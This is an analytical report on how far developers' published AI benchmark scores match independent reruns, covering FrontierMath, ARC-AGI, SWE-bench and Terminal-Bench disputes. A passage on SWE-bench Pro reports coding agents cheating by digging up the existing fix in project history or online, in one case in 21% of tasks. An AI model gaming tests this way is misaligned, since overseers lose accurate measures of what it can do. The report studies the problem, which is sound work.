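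The project's own pages are also inconsistent. The methodology page's example of a matched pair is MiMo-V2-Flash on GPQA Diamond, which scored 83.7% in the developer's report and 83.5% in Artificial Analysis's. The page calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the average bias, but the average bias is +5.0 points. The pages also give different counts of models (447 and 449) and benchmarks (291 and 350). These inconsistencies may come from updating some pages and not others, but they are a reason to read "+5.0" as "several points".

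The difference between countries is not statistically significant in either SPAR's analysis (p = 0.29) or Donahue's (p = 0.13). Donahue concludes that the evidence does not support treating Chinese developers as uniquely untrustworthy, and Epoch's table gives no reason to doubt that. Its five American models have an average gap of +1.6 points and its two Chinese models +0.1, though two models are far too few to compare countries.

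### What counts as a divergence?

Reuel and colleagues built a tool that combines published results from leaderboards, evaluation software and community contributions. By June 2026 it held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. When more than one organisation has reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, the tool subtracts the lowest score from the highest and flags a divergence if the difference exceeds 5% of the metric's range (five points for a percentage score). It flagged 94 of the 181 such cases, or 51.9%.

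That figure counts differences in either direction, so it is not the rate at which developers overstate their scores. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, range from 84.7% in LLM Stats to 98.9% from Artificial Analysis. LLM Stats collects developers' figures, so the independent score is probably the higher one here, by 14 points.

The tool can also flag a gap between two outside evaluators, with no developer involved. On MMLU-Pro, it flags Llama 3.2 because Hugging Face, which hosts open models, reported 20.9% and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of different sizes, so this 41-point gap may come from comparing a small model with a large one. The formula in the paper's appendix defines a party by its relationship to the developer, which would put these two organisations in the same category, but the worked example treats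 them as separate parties.

The tool sometimes misidentifies models, metrics and benchmarks. Its makers checked a sample of 200 names of each kind by hand and found that it had correctly identified 98.3% of the models, 86.7% of the metrics and 77.4% of the benchmarks. They acknowledge that merging two distinct benchmarks would create false divergences, while splitting one benchmark in two would hide real comparisons.

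The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. On a test with 30 questions, two runs that differ by two answers are 6.7 points apart, so the tool flags them. On a test with thousands of questions, a four-point gap would be strong evidence of a real difference, but the tool doesn't flag it.

Reuel and colleagues also report that only 7.2% of the model-benchmark pairs with scores from several parties show a divergence. That rate covers about 900 pairs, while the 51.9% covers only the 181 groups that contain scores from several organisations for the same metric. The tool cannot flag differences between scores that it files under different metrics. For instance, it keeps the accuracy that HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, reports for step-by-step answers on MMLU-Pro separate from plain accuracy. Many of the 900 pairs therefore had no scores that the tool could compare. The 51.9% is the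 better guide to how often comparable scores diverge, although 181 groups is a small sample from a corpus of 102,000 results.

Their most one-sided finding concerns the details needed to repeat a test. For ordinary benchmarks, they looked only for the temperature and the limit on answer length. For 180 pairs that had both a developer's score and an outside one, the developers' records contained 0.0% of these details and the outsiders' records 16.6%. For agent benchmarks, they also looked for the evaluation's plan and limits, and both were missing every time.

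An empty entry may mean that the developer didn't disclose the detail or that the software failed to extract it from a longer document. Either way, anyone who compares scores in bulk has little information about the set-ups. Donahue's pipeline uses recorded settings to decide whether two set-ups match, and relies on a language model's judgement when none are recorded. If his sources record as few settings as these, the language model decided most of the cases.

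### Why the averages look so different

SPAR's interval of 3.51 to 6.55 around its five-point average gap corresponds to a standard error of about 0.78 points. If the 194 pairs are independent, the individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 0.78 × √194, or 11 points. That spread is too wide for every developer to be adding about five points.

A mix of many matching pairs and a few large gaps fits the numbers better. Suppose four pairs in five agree exactly and the fifth differs by 25 points. The average gap is then 5 points and the standard deviation is 10. Real data would be less tidy, and many other mixtures would give a similar average and standard deviation, but gaps of about 25 points do occur when set-ups differ, as they did for Devstral-2 and Llama 3.1 70B.

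SPAR also reports a long tail in the distribution on the side that favours developers, and interprets this as confirmation of systematic over-reporting. But systematic over-reporting would shift the whole distribution upwards. A long tail suggests instead that a minority of large gaps pulls up the average, and mismatched configurations are most likely in those pairs.

Epoch's average gap of about one point and Donahue's of five can both be right. Large gaps are unlikely on GPQA Diamond because evaluators have few choices in how to run it, whereas Donahue's 15 benchmarks include tests that are harder to standardise. The pair of MiMo-V2-Flash scores he uses as an example comes from GPQA Diamond, and its gap of 0.2 points would not be unusual in Epoch's table.

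Reuel and colleagues flagged half of the groups, which is also less surprising given a spread of 11 points. With gaps that variable, differences of more than five points in either direction would be common. Their count also includes disagreements between outsiders, so it measures how much scores vary with who runs the test, whether developer or outsider.

### Rates by kind of benchmark

The evidence supports a reasonable estimate for multiple-choice tests and little more than a guess for anything else.

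| Kind of benchmark | Source | How often, or by how much, scores differ | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice (GPQA Diamond) | Epoch AI | 0 of 8 gaps significant, all under 3 points; developers about 1 point higher | One model per developer, none newer than August 2025 |
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | Reuel and colleagues | 6 models flagged, probably at least 6% of those compared | Counts disagreements between outsiders too |
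| Mixture of 15 benchmarks | SPAR | Developers 5.0 points higher on average | Matching errors likely to inflate the gap |
| Any benchmark with the same metric from several organisations | Reuel and colleagues | 94 of 181 groups more than 5 points apart | Includes mistaken identities and chance |
| Agent benchmarks | None | No systematic rate | Outside runs often missing |
| Safety benchmarks | None | No systematic rate | Few developers' scores to compare |

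Reuel and colleagues list 166 models with MMLU-Pro scores from at least two organisations, and only six of them diverge, which would be a rate of 3.6%. But the tool can't have compared the scores of all 166 models. It flagged 94 of the 181 groups across the whole corpus. If each of the six models forms one group, the other 88 flagged groups are on other benchmarks, so at most 93 of the 181 groups can be for MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro rate is therefore at least 6 in 93, or about 6%. Divergences are much more common on the other benchmarks, where at least 88 of at most 175 groups went over the threshold, which is half or more.

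Developers are the only source for 15.1% of the agent benchmark results in the corpus, the highest share of any category, and the choice of scaffold matters most on these benchmarks. For safety benchmarks the share is 0.8%, so outsiders produce nearly all the public results.

### Most scores are never checked

All these rates describe scores measured twice. In the corpus of Reuel and colleagues, only one party reported a score for 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. That party is usually an outsider who tested the model on a benchmark its developer did not use. Of the 213 results for GPT-5, for instance, only 27 come from OpenAI. For judging whether developers' scores hold up, the more useful number is 180, the count of pairs with both a developer's score and an outside one, which make up 0.4% of the corpus.

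The corpus misses some independent runs. For example, it lists FrontierMath among the benchmarks where GPT-5 has only a developer's score, although Epoch AI runs its own FrontierMath evaluations. Donahue's 194 pairs equal about 8% of the 2,315 developer-reported scores in LLM Stats, which suggests a higher but still low rate of checking. Some of the other scores may have had an independent run that his pipeline could not match.

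How often outsiders check a score depends heavily on the benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, 18 models in the corpus have a score from their developer, and 12 of those also have an outside score. LLM Stats' *MMLU-Redux* ranks 47 models on MMLU-Redux, an edition of the original MMLU with corrected answers. All 47 scores come from the developers, and none has been verified.

The checked scores are not a random sample. Evaluators choose benchmarks that are public, cheap and easy to run, and models that many people want to know about. Epoch's study used each developer's best model, the one most likely to be retested, and developers who expect a retest have good reason to be careful. Scores on obscure tests or minor models face less scrutiny, so they could be less accurate than the table suggests.

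A second bias works in the opposite direction, making discrepancies look more common than they are. People are more likely to rerun a score that looks too good, and they have more reason to write about a failed replication than a successful one. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines 662 discussion threads about 38 models on Hugging Face. Only 12 concerned benchmarks, and difficulty in reproducing published results was one of the complaints. Such complaints are poor evidence of how often scores are wrong, because a user who got the expected number had no reason to start a thread. Nobody knows which of the two biases is larger.

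Developers seldom include outside checks in their reports. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) sampled 40 technical reports at random from 64 about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found that eight included any third-party evaluation. The criterion was loose. The Mistral 7B report counted because it mentioned an independent human evaluation, which does not check a benchmark score. Two language models coded the reports, and a third settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that the passages they quoted exist, but no human has checked the results.

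The same review found that 22 of the 40 reports copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, while eight reran the competing models under one set-up. A reader who sees the same score for a model in three companies' reports may therefore think it has been confirmed, even if all three use a single measurement by the model's developer.

Before these studies, Mai and Liang (2024) had already written in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that developers often produced their MMLU scores in "inconsistent or problematic ways" that made them hard to compare. They tested the models themselves with one simple prompt, then published every prompt and answer along with the accuracy on each of the test's 57 subjects. This makes the scores comparable across all the models they tested, however each developer ran the test. The approach works well for a cheap multiple-choice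 test, but somebody has to repeat the work for each new benchmark.

An unbiased estimate of how often reruns differ from published scores would require rerunning every score or a random sample of them. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, posted on the forum LessWrong, proposes that outside auditors measure all the benchmark scores a company reports, as organisations such as METR already do for some safety evaluations. The auditor would test a checkpoint close to the final one and publish the results at launch. If the company wanted its own scaffold used, the auditor could run both that and a standard one and report both scores. Readers could then see how much of a gap came from the scaffold, which neither Donahue nor Reuel and colleagues could separate from other causes.

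## What explained the best-known disputed scores?

For a few well-known disputes, the companies and the outside testers have published enough detail to test the possible explanations. Statistics on hundreds of matched pairs of scores cannot explain why any one pair disagrees.

### o3 and o3-mini on FrontierMath

More than 60 mathematicians wrote FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems, for Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the answer is a number or another exact object that a program can check. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had solved 25.2% of the problems. Earlier models had solved no more than 2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

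OpenAI released o3 to the public the following April. Epoch published its own result on 18 April, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* puts it close to 10%. The gap had already been wider for a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when it could use Python, while Epoch measured 11%. Chance alone would rarely separate two runs on question sets of this size by more than about eight points, so both gaps need another explanation.

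In its methodology notes to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI suggests three possible reasons why OpenAI's results differed from its own. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, let the models use more computing power while they worked, or run them on a different set of problems. A fourth possibility is that OpenAI released a different version of o3 from the one it had tested in December.

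The difference in problems can explain only part of the gaps. OpenAI used a version of FrontierMath with 180 problems, and Epoch used a later one with 290. OpenAI's 25.2% score for o3 is about 45 correct answers. If all 180 problems had stayed in the later version, those 45 would have given o3 15.5% even if it had failed every new problem. But Epoch left out ten problems that it had published. If o3 had solved all ten of those and none of the new problems, it would have scored 12% on the later version, which is close to Epoch's result. The same worst case gives o3-mini about 17%, still well above the 11% Epoch measured. These calculations assume that Epoch dropped no other problems and that the models would solve the same ones again.

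Access to Python does not explain o3-mini's gap either, because Epoch's scaffold also lets the model write and run code. OpenAI may have had better tools or instructions, but it has not published them.

The best-supported explanation is that OpenAI used more computing. According to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said in December that o3 scored over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings". Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that OpenAI gave its models drastically longer to reason than customers could get, and that the models often used the time to find and fix their own mistakes. His comment was on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post by an employee of the European AI Office.

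Epoch's settings probably widened the gap. In November 2025 it raised its token limit tenfold, to a million per problem, because models were increasingly hitting the old limit. Its earlier runs of o3 and o3-mini therefore seem to have had only about 100,000 tokens per problem. Epoch has not published how many of those runs hit the limit, so the size of this effect is unknown.

OpenAI's and Epoch's o3-mini results also differ in a way that fits this explanation, since extra reasoning time should help most on hard problems. OpenAI reported over 28% on the hardest of the three difficulty tiers, almost as high as the model's overall score. Epoch found that o3-mini did much better on the easiest tier than on the other two, though it observed this at the medium reasoning setting and OpenAI used the high one.

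OpenAI has confirmed that the o3 model it released was different from the one behind its reported score. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model more for speed and everyday use. OpenAI has not confirmed any such difference for o3-mini. A mathematician who had contributed problems to FrontierMath guessed that OpenAI had reported the score of its best internal version, but testing the public version with a longer time limit would explain the gap equally well.

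The o3 results OpenAI published in December included a lower-bound score that matched what Epoch later measured, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. But the headline score was 25%, and customers could not buy the system that achieved it.

### Who owned the questions?

The argument over o3's score followed an earlier one over who had paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledged that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions, except for 50 problems for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal any of this and received it shortly before the o3 announcement, so many of the mathematicians had written problems without knowing that OpenAI had commissioned them.

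This alarmed people because the benchmark's main attraction was that models could not have seen the questions, as Fortune (2025) noted. OpenAI had only verbally promised not to train on the problems. The 50-question holdout was meant to settle the matter, but it was not ready when OpenAI announced its 25.2% score. Glazer said at the time that he believed OpenAI's number, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout. Holdout results still did not appear to be public in spring 2025, according to the mathematician who had commented on o3-mini.

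Contamination doesn't easily explain the drop from 25% to 10%. OpenAI had access to most of the problems in both versions of the test, so a model that had memorised solutions should have done well in Epoch's run too. Contamination could still explain the drop if OpenAI had trained only the December model on the problems, and no public evidence rules that out.

Later results on a harder set, called Tier 4, offer a better check. OpenAI had access to 28 of its 48 private problems, and Epoch withheld the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 at least once in two runs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Five of the eight were withheld problems, so it solved a quarter of the problems OpenAI had never seen, compared with about a tenth of the ones OpenAI had. With so few solved problems, the difference could easily be luck, but an unfair advantage would have made the model do better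 on the problems OpenAI had. These results are weak evidence about o3, an older model.

### The o3 preview on ARC-AGI

OpenAI's December announcements also included a result from ARC Prize, which had tested o3 on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The model scored 76% with limited computing and 88% without the limit. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the new o3 model OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% on the same hidden set at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. ARC Prize now calls the December model "o3-preview".

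ARC Prize could not get a usable score at the high setting. The model answered only 37 of 100 puzzles and got about 30 (82%) of those right, so its true score is between 30% and 93%. ARC Prize expected the true score to be well below 82%, because the model answered the easier puzzles first. At the medium setting, ARC Prize counted seven missing answers as wrong. If the model had got all seven right, it would have scored 60%, still 16 points below the preview's lower score.

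OpenAI did not make either measurement, so it cannot have created this gap by misreporting. The questions were also the same, but OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the model and the computing had changed. The released o3 was a different model that was tuned for chat, could also handle images, and could not use as much computing as the preview. OpenAI also disclosed that it had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the released model on it directly. This training probably improved the preview's score, though it can't have supplied the answers if, as seems likely, OpenAI trained only on the public puzzles.

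This result makes OpenAI's account of the FrontierMath gap more believable. On a test where an outsider measured both versions, the released model's best complete run scored at least 23 points lower than the December model. A 15-point fall on FrontierMath is therefore about what one would expect if OpenAI had measured the December model honestly.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, on 3 September 2026. The model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's Standard scaffold and 99.9% with one called Provider Adapter. The benchmark consists of small games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing.

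With the Standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that they fit in its memory. Astra can then build on its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at every reasoning setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
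|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting hardly matters with the Provider Adapter. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and reasoning switched off than with the Standard scaffold and maximum reasoning. The higher-scoring runs also cost less, at about $17,000 to $23,000 each compared with $26,000 to $50,000.

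The dispute concerned how OpenAI used the higher number. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold. The fair comparison is therefore with Astra's 62.7% on that scaffold, which is still a very large improvement. The comparison with Claude has the same problem. Nvidia built a scaffold that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, so part of Astra's apparent lead came from the software around it.

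OpenAI explained in a footnote that it had run Astra in its own scaffold, with two changed settings, to match real use better. It did not mention that the other models were run without this help. It also reports the best score at any reasoning effort. The draft it sent to journalists gave 98.6%, from maximum effort, and the published post gave 99.9%, from high effort. The average over the six effort settings is 98.3%, so choosing the best one added about 1.6 percentage points.

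Both of ARC Prize's scores are sound. They differ because one used the same scaffold for every model and the other used a scaffold adapted to each. Any programmer can use the features behind the higher score through OpenAI's public interface, but the computing behind o3's 25% was not publicly available. ARC Prize now publishes both scores for each model.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and promoted its high position on LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. The version on LMArena was specially tuned and differed from the one people could download. Voters' preferences depend partly on tone, length and formatting, so a company can raise a model's ranking by tuning its style without making it more accurate. Style does not affect scores on GPQA Diamond, where Epoch's score for the downloadable Maverick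 was close to Meta's.

Press accounts differ on what Meta conceded. Gülen writes that the company admitted to promoting scores from a different version than the one available to developers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, writes that Meta denied boosting its scores in this way, but that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results. She does not report which benchmarks he meant. His remark adds little to what outsiders had already worked out if he meant only LMArena. If he also meant the ordinary benchmarks, the GPQA match limits how much the company could have inflated its score on that one.

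### FrontierMath after its correction

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In 2025, an employee of the European AI Office had found that one of the published example problems, which had been online for four months, made no sense as written. The problem's author agreed that the formula was wrong and corrected it.

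Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath on 12 June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. The errors probably lowered o3's old scores, because a correct answer gets no credit when the answer key is wrong. But they cannot easily explain the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores, because both used the uncorrected problems.

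OpenAI's launch post for Astra gives its score on the corrected Tier 4 as 98% in the text and 97.6% in a table. Both figures are the same result, rounded in the text, rather than a developer's score and an independent replication. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, two of them public. Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems, each worth 2.4 points.

It is less clear who ran the test, though either way a second run would be needed to confirm the score. OpenAI says that it ran its GPT evaluations in its research environment or through its public interface. But Epoch withheld 20 of the original Tier 4 problems from OpenAI, and according to its notes on the corrected version, OpenAI still has access to only a subset. If Epoch still withholds some of the 41 problems, it must have run or graded at least part of the test. Epoch AI's *AI in math* ranks Astra first on Epoch's mathematics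 index but does not identify who ran Tier 4.

The withheld problems make contamination a less likely explanation for Astra's score. Epoch removed only seven problems from Tier 4, so at least 13 of the 20 it had withheld should remain. Astra missed only one problem in total, so it must have solved at least 12 that OpenAI had not seen, assuming Epoch has not shared them since.

The scores for the other models in OpenAI's table were less stable. Forlini compared archived copies of the launch post and found that the Tier 4 score for Claude Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's newest model, fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours, then rose to 83%. The post now gives 87.8% again. On 41 problems, those scores correspond to 36, 32, 34 and 36 correct answers. Astra's score did not change. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the checkpoint, scaffold and run, but this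 score fell by almost ten points.

### Sorting the cases by cause

| Case | Scores | Main cause | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath | 25.2% and about 10% | Different model and more computing | How much each contributed |
| o3-mini on FrontierMath | Over 32% and 11% | Different setup, probably longer reasoning | Whether OpenAI tested an internal version |
| o3 on ARC-AGI-1 | 76% or 88%, and 53% | Different model and more computing | The released model's score at high effort |
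| Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% and 62.7% | Different scaffold | Little |
| Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena | Tuned and released versions | Different model | What LeCun meant by "fudged" |
| Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4 | 98% and 97.6% | Rounding of one result | Who ran the test |

Different questions were not the main cause of any of the six gaps, although the larger question set may have contributed to the two FrontierMath gaps. The o3-mini gap is the least well explained. The released and tested models had the same name, OpenAI has not published its logs, and the explanation rests largely on a comment by Glazer, who works for the organisation that got the lower score.

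No public evidence shows that a developer invented a score in any of these cases. Meta's LMArena entry comes closest to a false report. The votes were real, but Meta used them to promote the version of its model that the public could already download, and a different version had earned them. OpenAI's conduct over o3 was less serious, because the model was not yet on sale in December and Chen had disclosed the heavy use of computing. Still, anyone who expected the released o3 to solve a quarter of FrontierMath overestimated its score by a factor of two and a half.

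A company can also mislead without reporting anything false. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, suggested to Forlini that developers are rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score, which they can do quickly before a launch. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, which builds benchmarks, gave her the more innocent explanation that the checkpoint, scaffold and grading often change until the last few days. He would like companies to report what they changed whenever they revise a score. Without that record, outsiders cannot tell whether a score rose because the company corrected an error or because it picked a better run.

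## Can scores on coding-agent benchmarks be reproduced?

Outsiders can often get within about five points of a developer's score on a coding-agent benchmark if they run the model in a scaffold that suits it. In a plain scaffold, they may fall 15 points short. A matching score is also weaker evidence of a model's ability than it is on a multiple-choice test like GPQA Diamond, because the most widely used coding benchmarks contain many faulty tasks, and models have seen some of the answers in training.

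### How a coding-agent test works

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. In one, a user of the mathematics library SymPy reports that a function for solving equations in modular arithmetic misses the solution x = 0. The model receives the report and a copy of the project's code from before the fix. It runs commands one at a time, using the output of each to choose the next, and then submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.

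The evaluator applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The others already pass on the old code and check that the patch has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Coding tests are harder to repeat than quizzes because the evaluator first has to rebuild each project's old software, some of which no longer runs reliably. The evaluator also has to hide the published fix, so Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes all project history dated after the bug report.

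Limits on the length of an attempt also matter. The model rereads the whole conversation at every step, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the tokens used, and a limit that is ample for a short attempt can cut off a long one.

### Epoch AI's rerun of SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks and leaves out 16 that do not work reliably on its machines. Leaving them out makes little difference. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* calculates that GPT-5 mini's score on the benchmark's own leaderboard would change from 59.9% to 59.8% without those tasks. A score could change by at most 3.2 points, if a model solved all the other tasks and failed all 16.

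The scaffold made a much larger difference. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that DeepSeek R1-0528 solved 33% of the tasks with Epoch's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a scaffold called Agentless. Some models often failed to use Epoch's tools correctly, and Epoch counted those attempts as failures. Part of the 25-point gap may therefore reflect difficulty using the tools rather than fixing the bugs.

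On 12 February 2026, Epoch upgraded its scaffold, its token limits and the environments in which the code runs, then tested its key models again. It reports that scores improved "significantly" but gives no figure in its notes. The models had not changed, so Epoch's earlier scores had understated what they could do. Comparing those scores with developers' own would have made the developers look less accurate than they were.

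Epoch now gives models two editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's, because many developers train their models to use one or the other. It limits each attempt to two million new tokens and 20 million cached tokens, and has seen models reach these limits only when something went wrong, such as getting stuck in a loop. It also publishes results from Claude Code and from Codex, OpenAI's coding product. By default, its graph shows only results from after the upgrade.

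SWE-bench had a similar problem with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that gives every model only a command line. According to the SWE-bench website, results from versions 1 and 2 are not necessarily comparable. Version 1 extracts commands from the model's text, while version 2 lets the model issue them through a dedicated interface. Version 1 also sets the temperature to 0 where possible, and version 2 does not set it.

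Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 97.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%, but neither can be compared with a developer-reported score for the same model. LLM Stats lists none for Opus 5, and OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026. Both Vals AI runs used mini-SWE-agent, a plain scaffold, and scored higher than the best developer-reported result, which is 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 according to Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by a company that sells coding tools. Plain scaffolds no longer seem to hold the best models back on this test, though the comparison is between different models.

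### SWE-bench Pro

Many developers moved to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) describes its 1,865 tasks, some of which would take a professional engineer days. The reference solutions change 107 lines on average. Developers and outsiders usually run the 731 public tasks, which cover four programming languages. Scale keeps the other tasks private, including 276 from the code of start-up companies.

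The nonprofit CAIS made the most useful reproduction because it ran the same OpenAI models in two scaffolds. One was Terminus-2, which offers only a command line, and the other was Codex. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares the results with the developers' scores:

| Model | CAIS, Terminus-2 | CAIS, Codex | Developer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
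| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not run | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not run | 51.6% |

In the plain Terminus-2 scaffold, the OpenAI models scored 7 to 16 points below OpenAI's figures. Switching from Terminus-2 to Codex closed 4.2 points of the 7.2-point gap for GPT-5.4, 12.4 of 16.1 for mini and 14.7 of 15.0 for nano. The smaller models depend more on the scaffold, so a plain one makes them look much further behind the full model than they are. GPT-5.4 mini trails GPT-5.4 by 12 points in Terminus-2 but by only 4 in Codex.

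The remaining gaps of 3.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.7 for the mini model are harder to explain. The simple formula gives a standard error of 1.8 points for a score near 55% on 731 tasks. If runs of the same tasks vary about half that much, as they did for Devstral-2, gaps of more than about 2.5 points are suspicious. But this is only a rough guide, and CAIS and OpenAI may also have used different machines, time limits or internet restrictions.

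Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.3 points higher in CAIS's test than in Anthropic's, even though CAIS used a plain scaffold, Terminus-2. An outside evaluator with an ordinary scaffold can therefore get a higher score from a model than its developer reported.

CAIS also found agents that searched the project's history for the existing fix or looked online for the corrected code. It hid the history and blocked five GitHub addresses before it tried to reproduce OpenAI's scores in Codex, but it warns that stronger models may find other ways to cheat. How often agents cheat depends on the scaffold. Morph cites a user who ran Claude Opus 4.6 in mini-SWE-agent on 100 tasks and found that it had exploited the history in 21% of them. The maintainers closed the user's report within a week.

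The table below compares the scores on Scale AI's own leaderboard, from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, with the developers' scores. The developers' scores for GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from Morph, and the others come from CAIS.

| Model | Developer's score | Scale's score | Gap | Scale's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 59.1% | −1.4 | mini-SWE-agent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 51.9% | +1.5 | mini-SWE-agent |
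| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 46.1% | +8.1 | mini-SWE-agent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | 45.9% | +5.7 | SWE-agent |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 56.4% | 41.0% | +15.4 | SWE-agent |

Scale's scores for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 agree with the developers' within Scale's margin of error of about 3.6 points. Both runs used mini-SWE-agent, though, and Morph notes that Scale has not said whether it used the version with the history loophole closed. Some of the agreement could come from leaked answers.

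Scale AI's scores also depend on how long it lets the models work. It listed GPT-5 at 23.3% in late 2025, and its current leaderboard lists the model at 41.8%. According to Scale's notes, some entries were run under an old limit of 50 steps and a capped budget, while the rest get 250 steps and no cost cap. The looser limits probably explain most of the 18.5-point rise, although the new entry also specifies high reasoning effort.

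OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the starting score had been 41.8%, the rise would have been 38.5 points instead of 57, so about a third of the apparent progress came from how Scale first ran the test.

Scale's private start-up tasks offer a check on leaked or remembered answers. According to Morph, GPT-5.4 scored 43.4% on them, almost 16 points below its public score, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.1%, a drop of about 5 points. If the private tasks were simply harder, both models should have lost roughly the same amount. GPT-5.4 may have been more familiar with the code in the public tasks, or the start-ups' code may have suited Claude better. Each model's score on the 276 private tasks has a margin of error of about six points, so the difference between the two drops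 is only just larger than chance would explain.

Scale's leaderboard does not include the models with the highest developer-reported scores, so it can't be used to check those scores. Morph lists them as 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 80.0% for Claude Fable 5.

### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench tests a wider range of command-line work, including software engineering, system administration and security. Version 2.1 has 89 tasks, and its leaderboard rules call for five attempts at each. The table compares developers' scores, as collected in R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026), with public leaderboard scores. The leaderboard scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 come from Terminal-Bench, and the others come from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*.

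| Model | Developer's score | Leaderboard, in developer's product | Leaderboard, in Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.0% | 83.4% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82.5% | 78.4% | no entry |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.3% | 75.7% | no entry |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.3% | 83.1% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | 78.9% | no entry |

All five developers reported higher scores than the leaderboard, by 1.2 to 8.6 points, even though the leaderboard runs used Codex and Claude Code. Anthropic's figures come from mini-SWE-agent, so Claude Code scored lower on the leaderboard than a minimal scaffold did in Anthropic's runs. Differences in the computers used may explain part of the gap. Anthropic found that resource limits alone could move its scores on the benchmark's previous version by six points.

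The choice of source also affects comparisons between companies. OpenAI's chart lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 78.9%, the same as the leaderboard, although Anthropic reports 82.7%. It lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 70.7%, which the Terminal-Bench maintainers had measured in Terminus 2. OpenAI therefore probably took its rivals' scores from public sources and used its own, higher figures for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

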